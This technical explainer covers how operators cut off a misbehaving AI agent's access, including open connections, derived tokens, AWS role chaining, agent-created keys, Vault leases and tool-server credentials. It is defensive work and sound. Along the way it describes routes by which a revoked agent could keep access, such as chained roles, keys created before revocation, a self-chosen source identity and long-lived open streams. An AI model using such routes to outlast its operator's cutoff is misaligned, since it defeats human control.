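A response can stay open after the check that allowed it. The server may answer a tool call with a stream of progress messages that ends with the result. If the agent made a slow call at 13:59, the result can arrive at 14:10 without another check.

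The client can also open a subscription, a stream that reports changes to the server's tools or data. According to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), a subscription ends when the client cancels it, the server ends it, or the underlying connection closes. The specification does not require the server to end the subscription when the token expires or is revoked. According to the guide to subscriptions for the protocol's Python library, a subscription that has been allowed stays allowed until the stream closes, with no check for each event. The guide advises developers to end the connection themselves when a caller's access lapses. The Ruby library by default sends a message every 15 seconds to keep streams alive, so a quiet stream may not time out.

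A subscription notifies the agent that something has changed, but the agent has to send a new request with a valid token to read the new content. The Python library's guide gives the example of a payroll file. A caller who isn't allowed to read the file could still learn that it had changed, and when, unless the developer adds a check. A tool call's response stream can reveal more because it carries the result itself.

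In MCP, the server must treat a closed response stream as a cancellation and should stop work on the request as soon as practical. An operator can therefore cancel the agent's call without the agent's cooperation by breaking the connection at a proxy, a program that relays traffic between the agent and the server. But the specification only recommends that the server stop work, and the tool may already have acted on another service.

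### How long can an open connection last?

If no one intervenes, the residual window of an open connection depends on what would have ended it anyway.

| Connection | The window lasts until |
|---|---|
| WebSocket or server-sent events | Either side closes the connection, or the network fails |
| gRPC streaming call | The call finishes or the connection closes |
| SSH session | The user logs out or the connection breaks |
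| Kubernetes exec | The command finishes, the connection breaks or the stream reaches its idle limit |
| Kubernetes watch | The watch times out, by default 30 to 60 minutes after it began |
| Mutual TLS connection | Either side closes it, or the network fails |
| PostgreSQL session | The client disconnects or an administrator terminates it |
| MCP response stream | The server finishes, either side closes the stream, or the network fails |

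Most connections that are checked only when they open have no fixed limit on how long they can stay open after the credential is revoked. A maximum connection age sets a limit. Suppose a connection opens at time *b*, the server allows a maximum age *a* followed by a grace period *g* for unfinished work, and the operator revokes the credential at time *r*. The connection can then stay open for at most *b* + *a* + *g* − *r* after the revocation. In the worst case, it opened just before the revocation and can stay open for *a* + *g*.

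If the agent's software would keep its database connection open until the migration finished at 18:00, the window without an age limit is four hours. With a 30-minute limit and no grace period, a connection opened at 13:30 happens to close at 14:00, so there is no window. One opened at 13:55 would last until 14:25, and a five-minute grace period would extend that to 14:30.

The possible damage also depends on how fast the agent works. For credentials that remain valid until they expire, *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (2026) gives the number of unauthorised operations as the agent's rate multiplied by the length of the window. The same calculation applies to a connection. At 20 commands a second, the agent could send 288,000 commands in four hours and 30,000 in 25 minutes. A connection age limit that seems strict for a human user may still leave an agent time to copy or delete a large database.

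### Ways to close the window

A server can limit connections in several ways, and each has a cost.

| Method | Longest window after the revocation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum connection age | Time left until the limit, plus any grace period | Interrupted work and repeated logins |
| Closing at token expiry | Time left until the token expires | Frequent renewal |
| Rechecking during use | One interval between checks, plus any delay in the information | Extra load and dependence on the issuer |
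| Closing on command | Time needed to find and close every connection | A complete record of open connections |

A maximum age limits how long a connection can stay open even if the agent keeps using it, whereas an idle limit only closes connections that are not in use. gRPC supports both, but Anderson's proposal for the settings made both defaults infinite, so neither limit has any effect until someone sets it. gRPC-Go's *Support max age* (2017) describes how the server first closes an old connection gracefully and then, after a grace period, by force. The grace period is also unlimited by default, so a long streaming call may continue past the maximum age if the operator sets only that limit.

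The server has to enforce the limit on connection age. Many programs that connect to databases close their own old connections, but a misbehaving agent may control those programs. PostgreSQL has no setting for maximum session age, so an operator needs a proxy that enforces a limit or a scheduled task that terminates old sessions.

Forced closure can interrupt legitimate work. A load balancer, which distributes connections among servers, typically cuts off connections that reach its age limit, and the client sees an abrupt reset. GitLab's programmers note this in *max_conn_age.go*, part of the software that connects GitLab to Kubernetes, and recommend that long-running tasks on the server stop before the cutoff. A short age limit works best when clients can resume their work. MCP subscriptions cannot replay what a client missed, so after reconnecting, the client has to subscribe again and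 fetch the current data.

Dunglas requires the server to close a connection no later than the expiry time of the token that opened it. A sample token in the draft lasts five minutes, so its connection would stay open for at most five minutes after revocation. Dunglas acknowledges that an expiry time cannot revoke a connection that is already open, and recommends a separate maximum age. If the token is long-lived, closing at expiry does little to help an operator stop the agent immediately.

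Closing a connection every few minutes is disruptive, so some applications let the client send a fresh token over the open connection. *WebSocket Authentication* describes a server that validates the new token and continues the session. This works as a cutoff only if the server closes the connection when no valid replacement arrives. Once the operator has revoked the refresh token, the agent should be unable to obtain a new token.

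A server can apply Park and Sandhu's second rule by checking the credential's status every minute or before every message. If it checks the issuer's current record every minute, a connection lasts at most one minute after its credential is revoked. Caching the issuer's answers lengthens the delay, as it does with token introspection. The designer must also decide what the server does when the issuer is unavailable. Closing the connections would turn a fault at the issuer into an outage for every client, while leaving them open would let a revoked agent continue.

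**Closing on command.** The fastest method is to record which credential opened each connection and close the matching connections as soon as the operator revokes that credential. The record is hard to keep complete because a service may run on many machines, each with a record of only its own connections. A machine that misses the revocation notice can leave a connection open. Shared connections are also a problem. If a proxy sends several clients' commands through one database session, the database can identify only the proxy's account, and ending the session may interrupt other users without preventing the agent from using the next one. The Python library for MCP has a function that ends every open subscription on a server, but it cannot end only the agent's.

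The operator should block new logins before closing existing connections, because client software often reconnects automatically. In PostgreSQL, this means revoking the account's right to log in and then terminating its sessions. If the operator terminated the sessions first, the agent's software could log in again before the right was revoked, and the new session would stay open afterward.

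## Do tokens obtained from the revoked token die with it?

At 13:45 the sub-agent in the example obtained its own one-hour derived token, meaning one that a program gets by presenting another token. The operator revoked the main agent's tokens at 14:00, but the sub-agent's token does not expire until 14:45. The sub-agent's token stops working at 14:00 only if the issuer recorded which token it came from and acts on that record, and many issuers do not.

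The main agent could instead have given the sub-agent a copy of its own token, which the revocation would have covered. But the sub-agent would have had all of the main agent's access, so a designer may prefer to give each sub-agent a narrower token.

### Token exchange

*RFC 8693* defines the standard way to exchange one OAuth token for another. The client sends the issuer the token it holds and can name the service and permissions it wants the new token for. It can also send a second token that identifies the program that will do the work. The issuer validates the request and returns a new token. In one of the standard's examples, a service receives an access token with a request and exchanges it for a token valid for 60 seconds at a backend service.

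After the exchange, the two tokens are largely independent. Jones and colleagues write that the exchange "does not create a tight linkage between the input and output tokens". The issuer may consider the old token's expiry time when it sets the new one's, but a later extension of the old token is not expected to affect the new one. Jones and colleagues say that passing on a revocation may be desirable, but they leave this to each implementation. The older revocation standard doesn't address this case, because its recommendations cover only tokens from the same grant.

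Revoking the original token prevents the agent from exchanging it again, since the issuer must reject an invalid token. However, the sub-agent may be able to exchange its own token for another. Unless the issuer limits each new token's expiry time, repeated exchanges could continue long after every token that existed at 14:00 has expired. The issuer may also supply a refresh token with the new access token, for clients that need access after the original credential stops working.

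A derived token can carry a record of its origin. The standard defines a field that identifies the program acting for the user, and after several exchanges this field can also list the earlier programs. An operator could use the list to find the sub-agent's token in logs, but a resource cannot use it to enforce the revocation, because Jones and colleagues require resources to ignore earlier programs when deciding whether to allow access. The list may also be missing. In what the standard calls impersonation, the token identifies only the user, so the resource cannot tell that an agent is involved.

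### Issuers that record the parent

In Keycloak, a widely used open-source issuer, revoking an access token does not revoke another access token obtained from it. Keycloak's *Configuring and using token exchange* says that tracking these chains would add too much overhead, and tells administrators to keep access tokens short-lived. The token in its sample reply lasts 300 seconds. With that lifetime, the token that the sub-agent obtained at 13:45 would have expired at 13:50, before the operator intervened.

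Keycloak lets an exchange produce a refresh token only if an administrator enables it. When an operator revokes the original access token, Keycloak also tries to revoke any refresh token from the exchange and any later exchanges based on that refresh token. This works only if the original token is still valid. If it has expired, the operator may be able to revoke another access token from the same client and user session instead.

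A derived token can have permissions that the original token lacked. By default, Keycloak lets a client request such permissions within the limits set for the client and the user, but an administrator can add a policy to prevent this.

Revoking the derived token directly may also fail. Red Hat's *Cannot revoke access token generated by Standard Token Exchange*, a bug report for Keycloak 26.4.0, describes a failed attempt to revoke an exchanged access token. The issuer returned an error, and a status query still showed the token as active.

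Vault is HashiCorp's program for storing and issuing secrets. When the holder of a Vault token creates another, Vault normally makes the new token a child of the old one. According to HashiCorp's *Token authentication*, revoking a token revokes the entire tree of tokens below it. HashiCorp says Vault also revokes their leases, which are its records of the time-limited secrets it has issued. Vault can also create "orphan" tokens, which have no parent and therefore survive such a revocation.

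But Vault can revoke only what it controls. In *Revoke Lease for an AWS Assume Role Secret*, a user reported that Vault showed a success message after revoking a lease on temporary credentials from Amazon Web Services (AWS), but the credentials still worked. Revocation worked when Vault had created a separate AWS user for the credentials. The difference comes from how AWS treats temporary credentials.

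### Why AWS does not recall a single session

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on temporarily, which AWS calls assuming the role. AWS then issues temporary credentials, and the period during which they work is a session. According to an AWS blog post on ending sessions, a role session lasts one hour by default, and an administrator can extend it to 12 hours.

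AWS's *Permissions for temporary security credentials* states that these credentials remain valid until they expire and "cannot be revoked". However, AWS evaluates their permissions at every request, so an operator can make the credentials useless by removing or denying those permissions.

Temporary access that a customer delegates to an outside product provider is an exception. AWS's *Revoke Temporary delegation access* describes a command that ends such a session immediately. The procedures AWS describes include no equivalent command for an ordinary role session.

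Disabling the credential that started a session leaves the session working until it expires or someone changes the user's permissions. CrowdStrike's *How Adversaries Can Persist with AWS User Federation* reports that incident responders commonly deactivate only the user's long-term credentials.

### Denying sessions by age

The AWS console has a button labelled "Revoke active sessions". AWS's *Revoke IAM role temporary security credentials* describes what it does. AWS attaches a policy to the role that amounts to the following rule:

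deny every action if the credentials' issue time is earlier than the cutoff time

A request made with temporary credentials includes the time AWS created them, so AWS can apply the rule without a list of sessions. The button sets the cutoff time about 30 seconds in the future to catch sessions that begin while the new policy is still spreading through AWS. AWS's *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* warns that policy changes can take a few minutes to take effect, so an old session may keep working for that long.

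Suppose an agent has a session in a role called Migration and has used it to assume another role, Storage. The operator presses the button for Migration at 14:00.

| Session | Start | Result once the policy takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's session in Migration | 13:20 | AWS denies every request |
| A colleague's session in Migration | 13:10 | AWS denies every request |
| The agent's session in Storage | 13:40 | It can continue until 14:40 |
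| A new session in Migration | 14:05 | AWS allows it |

The colleague loses access because the rule applies to everyone using the role. AWS warns that people may lose unsaved work. They can assume the role again and continue, though they may first have to delete old credentials that AWS's command-line program stored.

If the agent still has a credential that lets it assume Migration, it can also start a new session after the cutoff time. The operator should therefore remove the agent's ability to assume the role before denying the old sessions. The button also doesn't work for service-linked roles, which AWS services use for their own work.

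To avoid interrupting colleagues, the operator can deny a single session by name, using a policy that AWS provides. The denial must be explicit, because a resource such as a storage bucket can have its own policy that grants access. Removing the permission from the role would leave that grant in place.

### Sessions in a second role

The Storage session still works because AWS attached the denial to the Migration role. Using one role to assume another is called role chaining, and AWS acknowledges that a user blocked in the first role still has access through stored credentials for the second.

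Elastic's detection rule *AWS STS Role Chaining* notes that each new role assumption gives a fresh session of up to one hour. Attackers can therefore use role chaining to keep their access. If two roles can each assume the other, an agent could switch between them repeatedly, and the one-hour session limit would not limit its total access time.

Denying the agent's session name may not stop the second session either, because the caller can choose a different name when it assumes the next role. AWS also offers a label called the source identity. According to AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles*, nobody can change it during a session, and it carries over into every chained session. A policy that denies the agent's source identity can therefore stop both sessions without affecting colleagues.

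The label must be in place before the operator needs it. Administrators have to permit it on each role in the chain and control who sets its value. If the agent could choose its own source identity when it first assumed a role, it could pick one the operator would not think to deny.

If the sessions have no source identity, AWS recommends denying old sessions in the second role as well. An organisation-wide policy can list several roles at once, but it does not apply to the organisation's management account, which needs its own policy. The operator also has to find out which roles the agent reached, because denying the first role's sessions does not automatically deny sessions in the later roles. AWS logs each role assumption, so the operator can usually reconstruct the chain.

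### Heartbeats: access that ends when the parent stops

Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a design in which a sub-agent loses access unless its parent keeps renewing it. The renewal is a heartbeat, a short signed message that the parent sends at regular intervals. It works as follows:

1. The parent creates a key for the sub-agent and gives it a credential tied to the parent's own public key.
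2. Every ten seconds, the parent signs the number of the current ten-second period and sends the result to its sub-agents.
3. When a sub-agent contacts a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with the latest heartbeat.
4. The service checks that the heartbeat is recent, that the correct parent signed it, and that the sub-agent's own signature is valid.

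The service needs only a clock and a saved copy of the parent's public key, so it does not have to contact the issuer. The operator revokes the sub-agents' access by stopping the parent from producing heartbeats, without having to send a message to the sub-agents or the service.

The longest residual window for new authentications is:

*W* ≤ *F* + *h* + *ε*

Here *F* is the freshness limit, *h* is the interval between heartbeats and *ε* is the largest clock error. With a limit of 30 seconds and an interval of ten, the window is at most 40 seconds plus the clock error. The sum includes the interval because the service counts a heartbeat's age in whole periods. If the parent signs a heartbeat at 14:00:00 and the operator stops the parent immediately afterward, the service accepts that heartbeat until 14:00:40, which is the end of the third ten-second period after the one in which it was signed.

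Deochake measured a window of 39.2 seconds with these settings and reports a 90-fold improvement over OAuth. The baseline is 3,600 seconds, the full life of a one-hour token at a service that never detects the revocation. Against a five-minute token, the improvement would be 7.5-fold. A service that checks each token with the issuer could refuse the sub-agent in under 40 seconds if the issuer passes revocations on to derived tokens.

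### Tests of the heartbeat design

In one test, Deochake had five workers controlled by the language model GPT-4o-mini make repeated tool calls, then killed the program that coordinated them. With ordinary tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds observed, and their tokens would have lasted almost an hour longer. With heartbeats, they made 48 more calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that. Until they stopped, the workers with heartbeats made calls about as fast as the others, at roughly four a second.

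A larger test used 49 agents on four levels: one root, three coordinators, 15 workers and 30 sub-workers. After Deochake killed the root, all 48 others lost access within 16 seconds, under the calculated limit of 20. In a smaller test with three levels, the lowest agent lost access after 8.16 seconds, slightly more than the eight seconds its settings allowed, not counting clock error.

The protection does not depend on the model's cooperation. Deochake told one worker to ignore authentication errors and continue. It kept trying, but the check blocked all ten of its calls once the window had closed.

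### What the heartbeat design depends on

Every service the sub-agents use has to add the heartbeat check. Deochake suggests giving the underlying OAuth tokens a long life, such as 24 hours, because the heartbeats set the effective time limit. A service that accepted these tokens without checking heartbeats would admit a revoked sub-agent for up to a day, so adding the check at only some services could make the problem worse at the others. The check runs only when a sub-agent authenticates, so it does not close open connections or cancel requests that a service has already accepted.

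Someone who steals the parent's signing key can produce valid heartbeats indefinitely. The operator then has to tell every service to reject the key, which requires the network communication that the design is meant to avoid. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware that does not release it. This prevents theft, but a misbehaving parent that is still running and has access to the hardware can keep signing. The operator has to stop the signing, and revoking the parent's other credentials may not do that.

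A parent can in principle cut off one sub-agent by no longer sending it heartbeats. But in the published algorithm, all of a parent's sub-agents receive the same heartbeat, so the excluded sub-agent could continue with a copy of it obtained from a sibling.

The design also denies access to legitimate sub-agents when heartbeats don't arrive. With the settings above, a 40-second interruption stops them all. Deochake simulated 100 sub-agents and found that losing one heartbeat in ten caused services to refuse 0.15% of legitimate attempts. Sending three heartbeats in advance reduced this to 0.01%, but a sub-agent with three spare heartbeats could keep working up to 30 seconds longer after its parent stopped.

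Clock errors have a similar effect. If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, the window grows from 40 to 70 seconds. If the clock is fast, heartbeats seem older than they are, and the service may refuse legitimate sub-agents.

### Which sub-agents should lose access?

Vault and the heartbeat design both cut off everything below the revoked parent. This can remove too much when several agents share a helper, because one agent's misbehaviour doesn't necessarily justify withdrawing what another agent has authorised. *VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) proposes a more precise rule for these cases.

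Consider a workflow with four agents. The operator authorises a migration agent, A, and a reporting agent, B. Both delegate work to a data-checking agent, C, which delegates part of it to a search agent, D. Authority can therefore reach C and D by two routes:

- operator → A → C → D
- operator → B → C → D

Suppose the operator withdraws only A's delegation to C. A rule that removes the whole subtree below that delegation cuts off C and D. The reporting agent then loses its helpers, although nobody withdrew its permission to use them.

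Liu and colleagues treat the agents as points in a graph *G* and each delegation as an arrow, or edge. If reach(*G*) is the set of agents that authority can reach from the operator, withdrawing edge *e* should remove exactly this set:

*T*(*e*, *G*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* \ {*e*})

The backslash means "without". To apply the rule, a program lists the agents reachable with the edge in place, lists them again with the edge removed, and revokes those that appear only in the first list. Removing the edge from A to C leaves the list unchanged at A, B, C and D, because authority still reaches C and D through B, so no agent should lose access.

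| Delegation withdrawn | Whole-subtree rule removes | VERA removes |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | C and D | Nobody |
| Operator to A | A, C and D | A |
| C to D | D | D |
| A to C and B to C together | C and D | C and D |

The last case can cause errors during an emergency. If the issuer calculates the effect of each withdrawal separately against the original graph, it removes nobody, because each calculation treats the other route as still available even though both are gone. The issuer has to delete both edges first and then calculate who is still reachable. In tests on 200 random graphs, combining separate answers missed at least one agent in an average of 21% of cases.

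Revocation can also remove too little access when a workflow crosses organisations. Suppose D belongs to another company, and A's delegation is C's only source of authority. If the operator's system tracks only the operator's own agents, it cuts off C but not D.

### How much does the difference matter?

Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, a toolkit for building agent workflows. Thirteen of the 25 contained an agent with more than one parent. In 320 withdrawals where an agent had another valid parent, VERA always kept the shared agent and the subtree rule always removed it. These results follow from the definitions of the two rules, so they confirm only that the software works. They do not show how often operators would face the choice.

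Some evidence suggests that sharing is common outside the researchers' own workflows. They extracted 47 graphs from 28 third-party LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs had a component with more than one parent. But these graphs show how the code could run, not actual delegations, and 29 contained loops, which the rule cannot handle until they are unrolled into separate steps.

VERA calculates who should lose access in about two milliseconds for 2,000 agents, and checking the signed evidence takes about half a second. The main practical difficulty is that each delegation has to produce a signed record. If an agent passes a bearer token to a helper outside this system, the helper does not appear in the graph. Another system still has to deliver the revocation to each resource in time.

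The rule assumes that approval from either parent is enough. If C needs approval from both A and B, withdrawing either approval should remove C. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different calculation, as does a policy under which authority from B covers only work done for B.

That last restriction matters when A is misbehaving. C may still be carrying out A's instructions, and under VERA it can finish them if its permission from B covers the same actions. An operator who suspects that A has misled C should revoke C itself, even though this interrupts B's work.

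## What about keys and accounts the agent created before it was cut off?

The API key that the agent created at 13:20 has no expiry date. The agent needed its token to create the key, but the key works without the token. The service treats the key as a separate grant, so it still accepts the key after the operator revokes both tokens at 14:00. The key will keep working until someone disables it or removes the permissions it relies on.

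This key is a standing credential, meaning it has a distant expiry date or none, and it stays valid even after the session that created it ends. A derived token, such as the sub-agent's, at least expires within the hour.

AWS offers both types under the name "API key". According to AWS, short-term keys have the same permissions and expiry time as the credentials that created them, and last at most 12 hours. A long-term key belongs to an IAM user, a lasting account for a person or program within AWS. The command that creates the key has an optional expiry setting of up to 36,600 days, about a century. Without that setting, the key never expires.

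An agent may create credentials for legitimate reasons. A database migration often requires new database users, and a new application may need its own key. Deleting one of these credentials may break a program that now depends on it.

### Which account does the credential belong to?

The table shows the usual rules for several kinds of standing credential. Most of these rules come from the documentation of AWS, Google Cloud, GitHub and Microsoft. A service account is an account for a program, and an application secret is a password that an application uses to identify itself.

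| Credential | Default lifetime | Who can create it | If the creator's account is deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS access key | No expiry | Anyone with permission to create keys for the IAM user | Continues if it belongs to another user |
| Google Cloud service-account key | No expiry | Anyone with permission to create keys for the service account | Continues if it belongs to another account |
| GitHub personal access token | Depends on the type, but ends after a year without use | The user | Stops |
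| GitHub user SSH key | Ends after a year without use | The user, or a token with permission to add keys | Stops |
| GitHub deploy key | No expiry | An administrator of the repository | Usually continues |
| Microsoft application secret | Up to 24 months in the admin centre | An owner or administrator of the application | Continues |
| PostgreSQL database user | No expiry | A user with the right to create others | Continues |
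| Consent to a third-party application on GitHub | Until someone withdraws it | The user | Stops |

Whether a key keeps working usually depends on which account it belongs to, not who created it. If the agent signed in as one user and created a key for another, deleting the first user does not disable that key. AWS's *Manage access keys for IAM users* lists a limit of two access keys per user, and Google Cloud allows ten per service account. Checking one account is therefore quick, but the operator has to know which accounts to check.

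Anyone who holds a long-lived credential can also keep using it to get short-lived ones. Google Cloud generally prohibits a program from using a service account's short-lived token to get another token for the same account, because a thief could then renew a stolen token indefinitely. But the holder of a service-account key can keep exchanging it for new one-hour tokens.

Consents work similarly. When a user approves an outside application, the issuer gives the application its own tokens, and revoking the agent's tokens doesn't affect them. The user can withdraw the consent, which revokes every token associated with it, according to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*. An organisation's owners can't withdraw a user's consent, but they can block the application from the organisation's data.

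### GitHub keys that outlive their creator

A deploy key is an SSH key that gives access to a single GitHub repository, where a project's code is stored. According to GitHub's *Managing deploy keys*, the key remains active if the user who created it loses access, because it belongs to the repository. Anyone holding a key with write access can perform the same actions as an organisation member with administrator access.

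GitHub sometimes deletes a deploy key along with the token that created it. GitHub's *REST API endpoints for deploy keys* gives these rules:

| What created the deploy key | What the operator does | Does GitHub delete the key? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal access token | Deletes the token | Yes |
| Personal access token | Regenerates the token | No |
| OAuth app token | Revokes the token | Yes |
| GitHub App user token | Revokes the token | No |
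| GitHub App installation token | Uninstalls or deletes the app | No |

An operator might reasonably try to shut out an agent by regenerating its token, which replaces the token's secret value, but a deploy key the agent had already created would still work. GitHub recommends GitHub Apps as a more secure alternative to deploy keys, but a deploy key created through a GitHub App keeps working after the app loses access.

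On GitHub, the owners of an organisation can revoke a user's fine-grained personal access token, a type limited to chosen permissions. According to GitHub, any SSH keys created with the token continue to work. Revocation only returns the token to the user's control, and the user can assign it to the organisation again.

### Withholding the right to create credentials

It is safest not to let the agent create credentials at all. A person can create the database users and keys for a migration in advance. Many services have a separate permission for creating credentials. On GitHub, for example, a fine-grained token needs administrative permission on a repository to add a deploy key, so a token that can only read and write code can't add one.

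An administrator can also ban new credentials across an organisation. AWS provides a sample policy that stops everyone from creating or updating access keys. It doesn't cover long-term API keys, which are created through a different action that must be denied separately. The policy also blocks deactivating an access key, because that counts as an update, so an operator would have to delete the agent's key, which is irreversible.

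Google Cloud's *Restrict IAM service account usage* lists separate bans on creating service accounts, creating keys for them and uploading keys. The upload ban is necessary because a user can generate a key pair elsewhere and give Google only the public key. Banning new service accounts also prevents administrators from enabling some Google services, including its virtual machines, because these services create a service account when first enabled.

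Most of these bans apply only to new credentials. Google Cloud's restrictions are not retroactive. Under Microsoft's similar policies for application secrets, existing applications that break the new rules keep working and can still obtain tokens. A ban introduced at 14:00 would therefore leave the key created at 13:20 working.

Some controls also block existing credentials. If an organisation's owners turn off deploy keys, GitHub disables those already in use. According to GitHub's *Repository deploy keys are controlled by enterprise and organization policy* (2024), deploy keys are off by default in new organisations but remain on in those that existed before the change. AWS lets administrators deny a particular type of API key for Bedrock, its service for running AI models. Denying all long-term keys would block the agent's key without anyone needing to find it, but it would also block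 everyone else's.

### Forcing new credentials to expire

If a task requires the agent to create keys, an administrator can limit how long they last. With a one-hour limit, the key created at 13:20 would stop working at 14:20, 20 minutes after the operator intervened. With a 24-hour limit, it would work for 23 hours and 20 minutes after the intervention. Google Cloud offers limits from one hour to 90 days. AWS (2025) introduced a similar control that caps the lifetime of long-term Bedrock keys when they are created.

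On GitHub, fine-grained tokens that access an organisation last at most 366 days by default, while the older "classic" tokens don't have to expire. According to GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization*, owners can set a shorter limit for either type. GitHub then blocks members' existing tokens that exceed the limit from accessing the organisation, but doesn't revoke them.

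A program stops working if its key expires before anyone replaces it, so Google Cloud recommends keys without an expiry date for production systems and advises administrators to replace them regularly instead. Regular replacement limits how long a key lasts only if administrators know the key exists, so it doesn't limit keys that an agent created without their knowledge.

An expiry limit also does little if the key can be used to create more keys, because its holder could create a replacement before the first key expired.

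### Finding what the agent created

The operator can look for credentials the agent created in audit logs, which record who did what and when, and in the services' current lists of keys and accounts. The operator should start with everything the agent created since it began its task. If the agent created an account, the operator also has to check what that account created.

CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, typically delivers a record about five minutes after the action, but AWS doesn't guarantee this. A search of the log at 14:00 could miss a key that the agent created at 13:58, so the operator should search again later.

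AWS also offers a credential report, which lists an account's IAM users and details such as when each last used an access key, but it produces a new report at most once every four hours. If someone had requested one at 13:00, an operator who asked for it at 14:00 would get the same report, without the key from 13:20. The operator can get current information by asking AWS for a particular user's keys.

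Logs and lists can also be incomplete:

- PostgreSQL doesn't log the creation of a database user by default, and its list of users has no creation dates.
- An organisation's owners on GitHub can't see members' individual classic tokens.
- When a user approves an application while signed in through the company's single sign-on, GitHub may authorise the application's tokens for the organisation automatically. GitHub doesn't show these authorisations to users or administrators.
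- Most Google Cloud services, but not all, record who obtained the short-lived credentials behind an action as well as the service account that performed it.

The agent's record of tool calls and results can fill some of these gaps. GitHub lets anyone who has the value of a personal access token revoke it, even without signing in. If the agent's tool output contains the token, the operator can revoke it even if they can't see it in GitHub's lists.

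As a last resort in serious incidents, some large GitHub customers can delete all their users' tokens and keys at once. GitHub warns that recovery could take months. Even this doesn't delete deploy keys, so the operator still has to check each repository for them. GitHub's list of deploy keys shows who added each one, when they added it and when it was last used.

### How Vault keeps track of parentage

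HashiCorp's Vault avoids much of this searching, because it revokes a token's children and leases along with the token. The leases that HashiCorp's *Lease, renew, and revoke* describes can cover temporary accounts that Vault creates on other systems. In the migration example, Vault could work as follows:

1. The agent logs in to Vault and receives a token.
2. The agent asks for access to the database. Vault creates a temporary database user, gives the agent the password, and records a lease under the agent's token.
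3. The agent creates a child token for the sub-agent, which uses it to obtain a second database user.
4. At 14:00, the operator revokes the agent's token. Vault revokes the child token and both leases, then deletes both database users.

The operator doesn't need to know the names of the database users. The agent never needs permission to create them, because Vault creates them through its own account.

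Operators can also use Vault to revoke every lease of one type, such as all AWS access keys. HashiCorp describes revoking all tokens that came from the same login method. Each ordinary token has an accessor, a reference that an operator can use to revoke the token without knowing its value.

### Credentials outside Vault's tree

HashiCorp's *Tokens* explains that a token obtained by logging in has no parent. If the agent logged in twice, revoking one token would leave the other working. The operator has to block further logins and revoke every token the agent obtained that way. Vault also has a mode that revokes a token but not its children. Using it by mistake would leave the sub-agent's token valid.

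Vault doesn't store batch tokens, and an operator can't revoke one directly. Revoking its parent stops it from working, but a batch token without a parent works until it expires.

Vault also stores ordinary passwords and keys that people put there. These have no lease, so revoking the agent's token doesn't change a password that the agent has already read. Vault also doesn't track accounts that the agent creates for itself. If the agent's temporary database user can create other users, revoking the token doesn't remove them.

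### When the other system does not revoke the credential

To revoke a temporary account, Vault has to contact the system that holds it. HashiCorp's *Troubleshoot irrevocable leases* shows what happens when it can't. Vault creates a temporary PostgreSQL user, and the person following the exercise stops the database before the lease expires. Vault tries to revoke the lease six times, then marks it "irrevocable" and stops trying. If the database later restarted with its data intact, the user would still exist.

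The operator can then force the revocation, but this only guarantees that Vault deletes its own record. In the exercise, Vault reports success and the number of irrevocable leases falls to zero, although the database is still switched off. The operator no longer has a lease showing that the database user may still exist. HashiCorp warns that after a forced revocation, Vault's records may not match the other system.

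The database may also block the user's deletion. HashiCorp's *Vault Dynamic MySQL User Revocation Failure Operation DROP USER failed* describes this happening in MySQL, another widely used database, when a temporary user has created something such as a stored procedure or a scheduled event. MySQL still lists the user as responsible for that item and blocks the deletion until a database administrator assigns it to another user. PostgreSQL also blocks the deletion of a user that owns tables, so a migration agent that creates tables could cause the same failure.

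Vault's default commands for deleting temporary MySQL users don't work if an administrator has set Vault to create users restricted to certain network addresses. The commands only delete users that can connect from any address. HashiCorp's *Vault Database Secret Engine Leaving Expired Credentials Utilizing a Custom revocation statement* advises administrators to write commands that suit their database and check that the users are gone.

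Even after a successful deletion, the operator has to terminate the user's open sessions, because MySQL, like PostgreSQL, doesn't close them when an account loses its right to log in.

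## Do tool servers keep acting on the agent's behalf?

The tool server in the migration example has its own refresh token, which the operator did not revoke at 14:00. Suppose the server connects agents to the company's billing service. The agent presents its token to the tool server, which presents a different token to the billing service. After the revocation, the tool server rejects the agent's next call, but it can still use the billing service and may continue work it accepted from the agent before 14:00.

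The token that the server presents to the billing service is an upstream credential, which a tool server uses to access the service behind it. Operators can easily confuse it with the agent's own credential because the agent appears to be using the billing service directly.

### What revoking each credential stops

iximiuz Labs' *Securing MCP Servers and MCP Apps with Pomerium* sets up both credentials. The agent's software signs in to a gateway called Pomerium, which establishes who is calling. Pomerium separately obtains an access token from GitHub for each user, stores it, and attaches it to the requests it forwards to the tool server. The server uses this token to look up the user's GitHub name and repositories. Revoking the agent's access to Pomerium blocks its next request, but GitHub still accepts the token that Pomerium has stored.

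The table shows the operator's options in the billing example, assuming that each service detects the revocation.

| What the operator revokes | What stops | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's tokens for the tool server | The agent's new tool calls | Work the server has already accepted |
| The server's refresh token for the billing service | The server's supply of new access tokens | The server's requests, until its current access token expires |
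| Both of the server's tokens for the billing service | The server's new requests to the billing service, including those for other agents that share the tokens | Requests the billing service has already accepted |

A gateway can also keep renewing a token on the agent's behalf. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a gateway in front of dozens of tool servers in production. When a user signs in, the gateway stores the access token and gives the client software a session handle that refers to it. If the token has expired when a call arrives, the gateway renews it without asking the user. An operator therefore can't rely on the token's expiry to stop the agent, and has to end the session or revoke the refresh token.

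For some automated agents, administrators give the gateway an API key for the upstream service in advance, and the gateway adds the key to each call. Revoking the agent's own credential doesn't affect that key.

Many tool servers don't require a credential from the agent. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 3,233 of 7,973 servers, or 41%, accepted tool calls without authentication. Another 29% used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30% used OAuth. To stop an agent from using a server that doesn't require authentication, the operator has to block the connection or revoke the server's upstream credential, if it has one.

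### Why the server may not forward the agent's token

If the tool server forwarded the agent's token to the billing service, a single revocation could stop both from using it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids this practice, known as token passthrough. A server must accept only tokens issued for it. When it calls another service, it must use a separate token from that service's issuer.

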